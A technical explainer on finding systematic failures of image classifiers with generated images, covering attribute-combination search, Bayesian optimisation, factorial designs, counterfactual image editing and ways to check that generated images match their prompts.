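The vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified 300 out of 1,000 images as "snowplow" in a new, larger set for "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". It consistently recognised the minivan when only the size, the colour, the weather or the background differed from a plain rear view, so a search that changes one attribute at a time would have missed this failure. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans, and that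 a rear view hides the missing plough. They don't report results for images with just two or three of the changes, so some attributes, such as "small", may not be needed to cause the error.

A functional analysis of variance showed how many attributes matter together by dividing the variation in a score among single attributes, pairs and larger groups. For "police van", the combination of background and colour explained much of the variation. For "snowplow", it took at least three attributes to explain most of it. This is evidence that testing only pairs of attributes would have been too coarse here.

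The generator is unlikely to have caused the snowplow errors, because VGG16 answered "snowplow" for 25% of the images and ConvNeXt-B for only 1% of the same images. However, the images did not always match their descriptions. Many that were described as rear views were side views. For three of the five classifiers, the description with the lowest median probability of "minivan" was a front view with "sunny people", but the generator had often drawn no people. In such cases the search has found a prompt that leads to errors, but someone still has to look at the images to find out what the prompt actually produces.

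A second search checked whether image classifiers mistake people for apes, as Google's photo service did in 2015 when it labelled two Black people as gorillas. Metzen and colleagues tested 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background on two networks of the same type but different size. They compared only the probabilities for "homo" and "ape", so the results don't show how often the networks would choose "ape" from all their thousands of classes. The smaller network gave "ape" the higher probability for up to 25% of the images of some groups. Seven of its ten worst descriptions mentioned Africans, while eight of the larger network's ten worst were of Arab women. Demographic failures found in one network are therefore a poor guide to those in another, even one of the same type. The images for the worst description resembled one another, and Metzen and colleagues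 suspect that the failure affects a narrower group than the description implies.

### How much of the list a plain prompt reaches

Metzen and colleagues also measured how much naming the attributes in the prompt improves a search. They combined five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car into 100 slices, then generated two sets of 40,000 images. They generated the first set from the prompt "An image of a car", much like the first step of Wiles and colleagues' search. For the second, they used prompts that named a colour, a background and a type, with 400 images per slice. They then used CLIP to sort all the images into the slices.

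Every slice received at least half as many images with the attribute prompts as it would have under an even split. With the plain prompt, at least one slice received fewer than 4 of the 40,000 images, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Collecting 16 images of that slice with the plain prompt would take more than 160,000 attempts.

As expected, requesting every slice equally often produces a more even spread. CLIP assigned an average of 89% of the images to the slice named in the prompt, and at least 85% in every slice, so the generator could draw these simple combinations fairly reliably. The comparison is somewhat unfair to open-ended search because it leaves out the later rounds.

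### Using earlier results to choose the next test

A covering array is fixed before any images are generated, so the choice of combinations can't depend on the test results. If dogs in the rain turn out to be difficult, it makes sense to test more of them. Le Coz and colleagues do this with *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding the highest or lowest value of something that takes a lot of computation to measure, in this case the classifier's accuracy on a slice.

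The search begins with a few random descriptions, ten in their experiment, and then repeats three steps:

1. A *surrogate model*, which is cheap to run, learns from the results so far and predicts the accuracy on every untested description.
2. An *acquisition rule* uses the predictions to choose the next description.
3. The generator makes images of it, the classifier labels them, and the measured accuracy joins the surrogate's data.

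Their surrogate was a Lasso, a linear regression that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each description $z$ becomes a list of 24 numbers, one for every attribute value, with $z_j=1$ if the value is present and 0 if it isn't. The predicted accuracy is

$$\hat a(z)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{24}w_j z_j$$

The classifier's accuracy on white dogs seen from the side on a beach by day was 98% in sunshine, 94% in snow and 86% in rain. The surrogate would learn a negative weight for rain from these results, so it would predict lower accuracy for dogs in a rainy forest or city.

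A common acquisition rule is *expected improvement*. If $a_{\min}$ is the lowest accuracy found so far and $A(z)$ is the surrogate's uncertain prediction, the rule chooses the description with the largest value of

$$\mathrm{EI}(z)=\mathbb E\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\;a_{\min}-A(z)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The expectation can be high for a description whose predicted accuracy is mediocre but very uncertain, because the true accuracy might be much lower. Le Coz and colleagues say this rule inspired theirs. But a Lasso returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so their rule probably comes close to choosing the description with the lowest predicted accuracy each time.

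To compare search methods fairly, the researchers first tested all 1,032 descriptions. They built a dog detector from an ImageNet vision transformer by adding up its probabilities for 119 breeds, and generated 50 usable images for each description. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Every method could then look up results in the finished table, and the researchers knew in advance which 103 descriptions made up the worst tenth.

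Bayesian optimisation found all 103 after about 300 trials according to one of the paper's graphs, or after about 40% of the descriptions (roughly 410) according to its text. Random selection would find about 30 in 300 trials and need 1,023 trials on average to find them all. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the worst descriptions found so far, did almost as well as Bayesian optimisation. Combinatorial testing was barely better than random selection.

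That last result is weak evidence against combinatorial testing, which spreads its tests evenly and should therefore find the worst descriptions at about the same rate as random choice. It is meant to guarantee that every small combination gets tested, which the comparison didn't measure. In one of the comparisons, Le Coz and colleagues also mistakenly say that three-way testing selected 61 descriptions. Each combination of weather, location and colour occurs in at most six of the 1,032 descriptions, so covering every combination takes at least 172. Pairwise coverage needs at least 56, so the 61 descriptions were probably a pairwise set.

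The Lasso's success shows that each attribute in the dog domain made the task easier or harder by a roughly constant amount. The orange minivan failure was different because orange paint, snow and a forest each did little harm alone. A linear surrogate would have had almost nothing to learn from until the search happened to test the combination. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a slice that is difficult for a different reason from the others. A surrogate with terms for pairs and triples of attributes could represent such cases but would need more results to learn from.

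They also propose testing each description with about 20 images first and using 200 only for the promising ones. *FailureAtlas* (2025) uses a related search to find failures in text-to-image generators themselves, working layer by layer through combinations of objects and attributes.

### Factorial designs

Sometimes a developer mainly wants to know how much each attribute matters. Statisticians have studied this question for about a century under the name *design of experiments*. In the simplest designs, every attribute has two values, coded −1 and +1, and its *main effect* is the average result at +1 minus the average at −1. A *fractional factorial design* estimates these effects from a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

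The four minivan tests above form such a design and show its main weakness. Suppose a classifier fails on 40% of orange minivans seen from the rear, whatever the weather, and on no others. Its error rate is then 40% on one sunny test and 0% on the other three. The average is 20% for the sunny tests and 0% for the snowy ones, so sunshine appears to cause errors although the weather has no effect. These four tests can't separate the main effect of weather from the joint effect of viewpoint and colour, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*.

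A design's *resolution* indicates how serious this problem is. According to the NIST statistics handbook, a Resolution III design aliases main effects with two-factor interactions, which are the joint effects of two factors. At Resolution IV, main effects are free of two-factor interactions, but these interactions are aliased with one another. At Resolution V, both can be estimated if interactions of three or more factors are negligible.

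Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, applies these designs to vision models and states that eight runs are enough for five factors at Resolution IV. The design given is in fact Resolution III. It varies factors A, B and C freely and sets the other two by multiplying codes, D = AB and E = AC. Any factor multiplied by itself gives a column of ones, written $I$, so

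$$I=ABD=ACE=BCDE$$

The resolution is three, the length of the shortest word. The main effect of D is aliased with the interaction of A and B, and the other four main effects are also aliased with interactions.

No other choice of D and E would help. With eight runs, D and E must each equal one of the products AB, AC, BC and ABC. Only ABC avoids a three-letter word, and D and E can't both use it, since they would then always change together. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example about floor wax with D = BC and E = ABC, where every main effect is also aliased with a two-factor interaction. NIST's table lists eight runs for five factors as Resolution III and 16 runs as Resolution V. Using 16 runs would therefore fix the problem, and even with 16 images per run it would take only 256 images.

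The error doesn't affect Sarkar's measurements, because the experiments didn't use the eight-run design. They used 5,000 images in one case and 400 in another, with all factor values balanced, and so left the claimed saving untested. For each factor, Sarkar grouped the images by value and carried out an analysis of variance on the classifier's loss:

$$F=\frac{\text{variation between the groups' averages}}{\text{variation within the groups}}$$

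Both quantities are adjusted for the number of groups and images, so that $F$ is about 1 if the factor has no effect.

In the first experiment, a network learned to distinguish squares, ellipses and hearts from training images with two planted faults. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes appeared in only 5 of 40 possible orientations. The network classified 49.9% of balanced test images correctly. Orientation had an $F$ of 45.9, which reveals the second fault. Horizontal position, the first fault, had an $F$ of only 2.1, lower than the 5.8 for shape size, where Sarkar had planted no fault.

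The figure is low because the planted shortcut is an interaction between shape and position, which an analysis of one factor at a time largely averages away. A network that relies on position does well on squares at the left and badly on squares at the right, while the opposite holds for hearts. Averaged over the three shapes, every position is about equally difficult. The small remaining effect was still statistically significant with 5,000 images, but it would probably have disappeared with eight. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with strong interactions may need an analysis of several factors together.

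Sarkar used images drawn by simple programs, in which position and orientation are exactly as specified. A text-to-image generator that draws side views when asked for rear views would mix up the groups being compared. Further training on images chosen using the diagnosis raised the network's accuracy to 79.0%, less than the 82.4% reached with the same number of random balanced images.

### Which search to use

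It's worth first working out what it would cost to test everything. Le Coz and colleagues produced about 258 usable images an hour on one graphics processor, a V100. At that rate, 16 images for each of the 18,720 minivan descriptions would take 48 days, or half a day on a hundred such processors. Exhaustive testing requires no assumptions about how attributes combine, so it is the best choice whenever it is affordable. Otherwise, the choice depends on the purpose:

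| Purpose | Search | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave no small combination untested | Combinatorial, with $n$ as large as the budget allows | Failures need at most $n$ particular values |
| Find the worst slices quickly | Adaptive, such as Bayesian optimisation | Difficult slices have attributes in common |
| Measure the influence of a few attributes | Factorial, at Resolution V | Two values per attribute are enough, and the generator can set them independently |

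The first two methods also work well together. An adaptive search could start from a pairwise covering array instead of ten random descriptions. For the dogs, this would take about 60 trials and ensure that the surrogate's initial data included every pair of values.

### Failures outside the list

Testing every combination covers only the listed attributes. Le Coz and colleagues tested all 1,032 of their descriptions, none of which mentions sunglasses or umbrellas, but the generator put sunglasses on a dog at the beach and added an umbrella in the rain. If these objects caused errors, the analysis would attribute the errors to the beach or the rain. An open-ended search, or an agent such as that of Li and colleagues, might detect the objects and suggest them as new attributes.

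Failures can also lie between the values on the list. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, placed a purple coupe on a foggy street and varied its angle. An object detector mistook the car for a suitcase in all 16 images at −80 degrees but recognised it in all 16 at −70 degrees. A list with only "front", "side" and "rear" would probably miss such a narrow failure. But the 16 images at each angle use the same picture of the car against different backgrounds, so a flaw in one picture could also explain the result.

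Using finer values increases the number of combinations further, since a full turn in steps of 10 degrees is an attribute with 36 values. Finer values are also hard to control with text prompts. When Boreiko and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a car rotated by 50 degrees, the angle was neither correct nor consistent. They therefore used separate models to cut out a car, recolour it, rotate it and paint in a background, which took about 50 seconds per image.

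## Changing one property at a time

Suppose we ask a generator for "a photo of a plate" and then for "a photo of a plate in the grass". Each picture starts from its own random noise, so the shape of the plate, the camera angle and the light differ too. These random differences average out over many pictures, but other changes tend to come with the grass, such as an outdoor setting and daylight. A *confounding shift* is an unrequested change of this kind, and it may be the true cause of an error we blame on the grass.

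A confounding shift can also arise before we request any property, because the generator's typical plate may not look like the plates in the dataset.

### Empty plates

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with Stable Diffusion and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The classifier recognised only 2% of the pictures generated from "a photo of a plate in the grass", but the grass caused only part of this failure. When they used a method that matches the generated plates to those in ImageNet, the grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%.

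The cause was the food. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were almost always empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. Vendrow and colleagues then used their own method to generate empty plates, and the classifier recognised only 6% of them. If we count all of Stable Diffusion's plates as empty, the four results form a small table:

| | No grass requested | In the grass |
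|---|---|---|
| Plates like those in ImageNet | 90% | 75% |
| Empty plates | 6% | 2% |

The best and worst results are 88 points apart. Removing the food accounts for 73 of those points if we do it after adding the grass, and 84 if we do it before.

The generated empty plates might still have looked odd in some other way. Vendrow and colleagues therefore photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs. The results confirmed that the classifier failed because the plate was empty. The photographs were too few to estimate an error rate, but they make it unlikely that the failure was an artefact of the generator.

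A comparison with the baseline failure rate would have shown that the classifier did badly on Stable Diffusion's plates whatever the prompt added. But it would not have revealed the effect of grass. The classifier already got almost all empty plates wrong, so grass could lower its accuracy by only 4 points instead of 15.

Whether the classifier is wrong about empty plates is also debatable. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which defines this sense of "plate" as a main course served on a plate. By that definition, an empty plate doesn't belong to the class. A developer who wants to recognise crockery still has a problem, but collecting photographs of picnics would not solve it.

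### Learning a word for each class

The method that produced the matched plates is *textual inversion*, which teaches a generator a new "word" from sample images. Vendrow and colleagues apply it to one class at a time:

1. They add a new token $S_c$ for class $c$ to the generator's vocabulary. The generator represents it by a vector $v_c$, as it does any other word.
2. They add noise to a training image of the class, and the generator predicts this noise from the noisy image and a prompt such as "a photo of a $S_c$". They adjust $v_c$ to improve the prediction and leave the generator's own weights unchanged.
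3. After 3,000 such adjustments, they put the token into an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a $S_{\text{plate}}$ in the grass".
4. They use CLIP to discard pictures that don't show the object or the requested property clearly enough.

The second step is the generator's normal training task with a single vector left to learn:

$$v_c=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb E_{x,\varepsilon,t}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,v)\rVert^2$$

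Here $x$ is a training image of the class, $x_t$ is the same image with noise $\varepsilon$ added for step $t$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of the noise. The learned vector need not correspond to any English phrase, so it can capture details hard to describe in a prompt, such as which subspecies of wolf the dataset contains or what kind of columns its arch bridges have. Vendrow and colleagues released the tokens for all 1,000 ImageNet classes under the name ImageNet\*.

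They used these tokens to test many classifiers on 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, style and similar properties. For each change, they compared a classifier's accuracy on pictures with the change to its accuracy on pictures made from the same tokens without it, so any remaining mismatch with ImageNet affects both measurements. "In the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average. Classifiers that were more accurate on the unchanged pictures were also clearly more accurate on objects in water, but their advantage was smaller under studio lighting. Improving a model's general accuracy may therefore help with some weaknesses but do little for others.

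The token captures whatever the training images have in common, including the surroundings. If most bees in the dataset sit on flowers, pictures generated with the "bee" token will probably include flowers too. This makes the baseline pictures more faithful to the dataset, but it also makes a bee without a flower harder to generate. Each prompt still produces a new picture, so adding grass to the prompt can also add daylight.

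### Editing a real photograph

Prompts can be avoided as a source of new scenes by starting from a labelled test photograph and changing one thing in it. *BiasEdit* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that editing preserved much more of the original image than generating a new one from text. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built a test of image classifiers on this idea. It has five steps:

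1. **Caption the photograph.** A captioning model might write "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table".
2. **Change one element of the caption.** A language model might replace "wooden table" with "marble table". It can change the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the medium (from a photograph to a painting, for example). A filter rejects changes too close in meaning to the class name, since those could change the correct label.
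3. **Invert the photograph.** Stable Diffusion runs backwards to find noise from which it can recreate the picture.
4. **Regenerate it with the new caption.** For part of the process, the generator reuses the attention maps of the original, which record how parts of the image relate to one another and to the words. This keeps the layout in place.
5. **Filter the results.** CLIP checks whether the picture changed in the same way as the caption.

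The third step needs a correction. When the generator runs forwards again, it makes one prediction with the caption and one with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference between them. It therefore drifts away from the original photograph. Prabhu and colleagues counter the drift by adjusting the vector $\varnothing_k$ that stands for the empty caption at each step $k$:

$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\;\lVert z_{k-1}-S_{k-1}(\hat z_k,\varnothing_k,c)\rVert^2$$

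Here $z_{k-1}$ is the state recorded on the way to the noise, and $S_{k-1}$ is one denoising step from the current state $\hat z_k$ with caption $c$.

For the final filter, let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's image and text networks, $x$ and $x'$ the pictures before and after the edit, and $c$ and $c'$ their captions. The filter uses the cosine between the two changes:

$$\frac{\bigl(E_I(x')-E_I(x)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(E_T(c')-E_T(c)\bigr)}{\lVert E_I(x')-E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(c')-E_T(c)\rVert}$$

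A constant modality gap cancels here too. (The paper's formula is 1 minus this cosine, but its algorithm keeps pictures with high values, so the "1 minus" is presumably a slip.) LANCE also uses this score to decide how long to hold the attention maps fixed, since changing the weather requires more freedom to alter the picture than changing a colour.

### What the controls rule out

Prabhu and colleagues applied LANCE to 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings, and obtained 781 edited images. They also tested two control sets. The first contained reconstructions, made by passing photographs through the generator with their captions unchanged. For the second, a language model replaced a random word in each caption.

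| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructions | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Random word changed | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions show that passing an image through the generator barely lowers accuracy, but a reconstruction changes the image much less than an edit does. On FID, a standard measure of how far a set of images differs from a reference set, the reconstructions scored 13.6 and the LANCE edits 55.4. The random edits scored 51.6, so they are a fairer comparison. They account for only about 1 of the 5.9 points of accuracy that the ResNet-50 lost, but for 6.1 of the 8.0 that CLIP lost. By top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the top five, the random edits were slightly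 harder for the ResNet-50 than LANCE's (92.3% against 93.0%).

Neither control accounts for differences in the number of edited images per class. LANCE produced more usable edits for some classes, such as swimming caps, than for others, such as hockey pucks. Edited swimming caps were also among the hardest images for all the classifiers. Their extra weight could lower the average accuracy on edited images even if no edit had any effect. Comparing each edited image with its own original would remove this problem.

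### Edits that change the correct answer

An edit can also remove the object that the label names. One of LANCE's edits turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". To find out how common this was, Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 edited images. On average, the raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images.

The remaining 5% could explain much of the drop. Suppose the ResNet-50 had recognised the usual 79.9% of these photographs before the edit and got none of them right afterwards. They would then account for

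$$0.05\times79.9\approx4.0$$

of the 5.9 points, leaving about 1.9 for genuine weaknesses. The same calculation gives 4.3 of 6.4 points for ViT-B and 2.8 of 8.0 for CLIP. For ConvNeXt, it gives 4.3 points, which covers the entire drop of 4.2.

These figures assume that the classifier fails on every altered image, but the 5% is uncertain because it corresponds to two or three of the 50 images. A rate of 7.3% would be enough to explain the ResNet-50's whole drop, and a sample of 50 can't rule out that rate.

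The top-five results suggest that altered labels explain less than this. If the objects had vanished from 5% of the images and the ResNet-50 had stopped listing them, its top-five accuracy would have fallen by 4.8 points rather than 2.9. However, classifiers recognise these objects partly by their surroundings, so a label may well stay in the top five after the object has gone.

The drop is weak evidence of how fragile the classifiers are. LANCE is more useful for suggesting hypotheses about how they fail. When it replaced huskies with schnauzers, the ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled, and the classifier's confidence also fell with other breeds that commonly pull sleds. Changing photographs to paintings lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy in 14 of the 15 classes.

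Even when the label is still correct, an edit may change more than one property. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", the word "middle-aged" also changed the woman's clothes. If the classifier then fails, the cause may be the clothes rather than her age.

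Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence the most, but the human raters judged these edits the least successful because they sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. Some of the classifiers' apparent sensitivity to backgrounds may therefore come from changes to the object.

### What newer editors change by accident

LANCE used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer editors take an instruction, such as "replace the seagulls with pigeons", so they don't need a caption of the whole image. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) edited everyday and driving photographs with two of them, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, to test models that answer questions about images. Switching between the two editors changed the average score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

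Ding and colleagues still had to check every edit. Their program outlines the object to be changed, aligns the original and edited pictures, and counts the pixels that changed. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. About a fifth of the rejected edits passed on a second attempt, and the rest were discarded. On 128 edits, two human judges agreed with the program in 90% and 95% of cases, and with each other in 87%. This is good evidence that the program recognises successful edits about as well as a person does. But it allows almost 30% of the pixels outside the outline to change, which is a lot for a test of one property. It also can't detect unrequested changes to the object itself, because it only counts changed pixels.

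Unintended changes are common enough to matter. In examples from *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit altered a fox and a woman's appearance although the instructions concerned neither, and it sometimes moved the viewpoint. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) warns that edits restricted to the face may change a person's apparent age or expression, and sometimes the hair or collar. It therefore presents its results as differences under one editing procedure and does not claim to have isolated a single cause.

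Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, edited generated aerial pictures with Google's Imagen 3. When it changed the weather in one picture from cloudy to sunny, it also changed the positions and colours of the cars, although they had instructed it to preserve everything else. If a car detector did worse on the sunny version, we couldn't tell whether the sunshine or the changes to the cars had caused it.

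Some edits have the opposite fault and change too little. Imagen 3 left one sunny scene unchanged when asked for clouds, and it often failed to remove small cars. Panev and colleagues edited images to balance the weather in their dataset, but the imbalance almost doubled. In an example from *SafeFix* (2025), a request for red hair turned the background reddish and left the hair unchanged.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured both faults in edits by an older inpainting model, using datasets in which the true outline of each object was known. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases. However, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check switched the background to the other kind, for example from land to water. Failed edits make the measured drop in accuracy too small. If a new background lowers accuracy by 20 points but only 14% to 43% of the edits succeed,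 the measured drop is about 3 to 9 points.

Comparing pixels may also be the wrong way to check an edit. In medicine, an edit meant to show a disease at a later stage should still show the same patient. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tests this by asking image readers whether two retinal images show the same eye, with pairs of real images as a control.

### Edits that should change nothing

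The simplest control for an instruction-based editor is to tell it to change nothing. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit received this instruction for 500 images. A question-answering model, Qwen3.5-9B, then changed its answer on 3.6% of them under one way of prompting and on 8.0% when it reasoned step by step. Some of these answers might also have changed if the model had been asked about the original image again. Removing an object had a much larger effect, so traces left by the editor don't explain most of that effect, but a real effect of only a few points would be hard to detect. Measuring changed answers as well as accuracy helps. LANCE's reconstructions left the ResNet-50's accuracy unchanged, which would also happen if equal numbers of answers had changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

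A related precaution is to compare edited images with regenerated ones rather than the original photographs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this by passing the unedited images through the same Gemini image model that makes the edits. Any traces the model leaves should then appear in both sets of images.

An instruction to change nothing is an imperfect control because it still alters the image, but less than a real edit does. *What Generation Knows* (2026) addresses this by making a control image that changes the same region as the real edit by the same amount in pixel values, but leaves the subject's meaning intact. A simpler control for a background test is a placebo edit, such as replacing one forest with another. In Alavi's experiments, a test that compared edits with simple flips, crops and colour changes wrongly confirmed 10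 of 30 placebo edits as meaningful. The test confirmed none when it used placebo edits for the comparison.

### Failures that need several changes

Even a perfect edit of one property can fail to reveal a weakness if other cues keep the prediction the same. Alavi trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial cues, including a coloured tint and a border, that usually matched the label. A test that varied one cue at a time and looked for changed predictions found none of the cues in three of five runs, because the other seven outweighed the one being varied. A test that measured changes in the network's score found all eight. It's therefore worth recording the score for each edit as well as the predicted label.

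Scores help less when a property matters only in combination with others, as with Metzen and colleagues' orange minivans in snowy forests. An editor could change the colour, the weather and the background in turn, and Ding and colleagues already chain two edits, but each additional edit could accidentally change something else.

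## Checking that generated images show what the prompt asked for

Researchers who measure a classifier's error rate on generated images use the object named in the prompt as the true label, so the error rate is only as reliable as the generator. Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side and got a picture with a lemon but no saltshaker. A classifier would be right not to label this picture "saltshaker", but the search would count that as an error.

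Metzen and colleagues distinguish three faults, each of which distorts the measured failure differently:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object (an *off-class image*) | A lemon without the saltshaker | Raises it |
| Missing attribute | A side view of a minivan instead of a rear view | Usually moves it towards the baseline |
| Unlike any photograph | An unrealistic ladybug in a plastic bag | Can raise or lower it |

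Images that lack the requested attribute make a failure look weaker than it is, as failed edits do. The last fault, traces left by the generator, is a matter of degree. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that classifiers trained to tell generated images from real ones mostly did so with over 98% accuracy. Nearly every generated image therefore carries some trace of its origin, but the trace matters only if it changes the tested model's answer.

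### How off-class images inflate the error rate

Suppose a share $e$ of the images lacks the object, and the tested model fails on a share $f$ of the images that do show it. If the model never gives the prompted label to an image without the object, the observed error rate is

$$o=(1-e)f+e$$

With $e=1.45\%$ and $f=0.5\%$, the observed rate is 1.94%. Generator errors account for 1.45 of these 1.94 points, about three quarters of the apparent failures.

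Wiles and colleagues estimated Imagen's error rate themselves by generating ten images for each of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A and counting the faulty ones. Of the 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family. The lower figure is relevant here because their main search doesn't count confusions within a family as errors.

This average can't apply to every class. With plain prompts, they observed error rates of 0.11% for Persian cats, 0.48% for flies and 0.93% for crayfish, and the formula implies that $e$ can't exceed the observed rate. The faults must be concentrated in other classes, such as porcupines, the only class that Imagen got systematically wrong. Ten images per class are too few to find the other faulty classes, since a class with no faults among ten images could still have a fault rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

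Comparing two prompts removes the problem only if $e$ is the same for both. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the classifier's error rate on flies from 0.48% to 4.11%. If flowers made no difference to the classifier, roughly 4% of the flower pictures would have to lack a fly to produce this rise. That is conceivable because a longer prompt gives the generator more to get wrong. If the generator sometimes drew a bee instead of a fly, that would also explain the reported confusion between flies and bees.

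### Better prompts and the median

The easiest precaution is a clearer prompt. Adding a broader term in brackets, as in "fly (insect)", helps with names such as "walking stick", which can mean a cane or an insect. Metzen and colleagues gave the class word in their prompts a weight of 1.5, which they chose in a test with planted failures. The test used CLIP-based classifiers that confused cars with trucks for one combination of colour, background and car type, and they recorded how high their search ranked that combination among 100.

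A weight of 1.5 worked better than 1, while higher weights produced visible flaws and worse results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than versions 2 and 2.1, which followed the prompts less faithfully. The search worked well even with only five denoising steps, although image quality dropped considerably. In this test, showing what the prompt asked for mattered more than looking realistic, but other classifiers may be more sensitive to flaws than CLIP.

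Metzen and colleagues use the median loss, which a few off-class images barely affect. If the loss is 0.05 on 13 images and 1 on three off-class images, the mean is 0.23 but the median is still 0.05. However, the median also hides real errors on a minority of the images. A search that ranks slices by their median loss would probably miss flies on flowers, because the classifier gets 96% of them right.

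The median also doesn't help when most images for a prompt don't show the intended class. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their search might then report a false failure, which they couldn't reliably detect without something like a human check.

### Filtering with CLIP

Vendrow and colleagues filter generated images with CLIP, which scores each image against two captions, one for the class ("a photo of a dog") and one for the requested change ("a photo on the beach"). They set the class threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of real validation photographs, so a fifth of the real photographs would fail. To set the threshold for the change, they inspect a few generated images around each of several percentiles and choose the lowest percentile at which all the inspected images show the change.

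The filter kept 92.6% of the plain pictures but only 48.3% of those in the rain and 29.9% of those that also had to include a person. At 29.9%, getting 16 usable images takes about 54 attempts. Vendrow and colleagues dropped classes with fewer than five images left and compared the others with plain pictures of the same classes. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes the classes for which the change was hardest to generate. Crowd workers found both the objects and the changes easier to recognise in the filtered images.

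A high CLIP score is weak evidence of realism. 92.6% of generated plain pictures passed the class threshold, compared with 80% of the real photographs used to set it. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that generated images were less useful for training than real ones, even though CLIP scored them as high or higher. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) found no consistent improvement from discarding the 10%, 25% or 50% of generated training images that CLIP ranked lowest.

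Measuring a filter's mistakes requires human labels. *CNS-Bench* (2025) collects them for series of images that start from the same noise but have increasingly heavy snow or an increasingly strong cartoon style. Annotators judge whether each image still shows the class, so their labels show whether a filter starts rejecting images too early or too late in the series.

### Comparing several classifiers

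If another classifier recognises the object in the same images, the object is probably there. This check takes almost no extra work. Metzen and colleagues used it for the orange minivans, which VGG16 labelled "snowplow" far more often than ConvNeXt-B did. The comparison shows that few of the images depict snowplows, but it doesn't show that all the others depict minivans.

The same reasoning limits the share of faulty images in Wiles and colleagues' large collections of errors. They ran three more extensively trained classifiers on the pictures that their ResNet-50 had misclassified, and the best of the three failed on 39%. So at most about 39% of these pictures are off-class, assuming that the best classifier didn't guess the label from the surroundings. For the pictures misclassified by their vision transformer, the limit is 50%. The true shares are probably lower, because the better classifiers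 have weaknesses too. If every classifier fails on an image, this check doesn't show whether the image is faulty or the classifiers share a weakness.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check attributes as well as objects by answering questions about the image. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) observed in *FineGRAIN* that a model shown the prompt is more likely to say that the image matches it. They therefore use a language model to turn the prompt into neutral questions, such as "What color is the sheep?", and then compare the answers with the prompt.

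In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for failures of image generators and check the images by having a model answer multiple-choice questions. The options include the right answer, up to five visually similar alternatives, "Others" and "Can not answer". People agreed with the model's answers in 96% of cases for objects and in 84% or 86% for attributes (the paper gives both figures).

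Hayes and colleagues reached only 67.4% agreement with people on prompts chosen because some generators succeeded and others failed. VQAScore, an older measure that gives the model the prompt, reached 57.7%. In the counting and long-text categories, where Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance, none of their five generators produced a correct image, so a judge that always answered "wrong" would have agreed with people every time.

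Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that combine several reference pictures, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 85% of 5,924 decisions. The kappa was 0.64, which implies about 59% agreement by chance alone.

Other measurements suggest that model judges are fairly good at detecting missing attributes but worse at detecting visual flaws. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with people most on prompts about objects, where most errors were missing attributes, and less on text within images. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a model judged relevance to the prompt about as consistently as people did, but was too lenient on visual defects.

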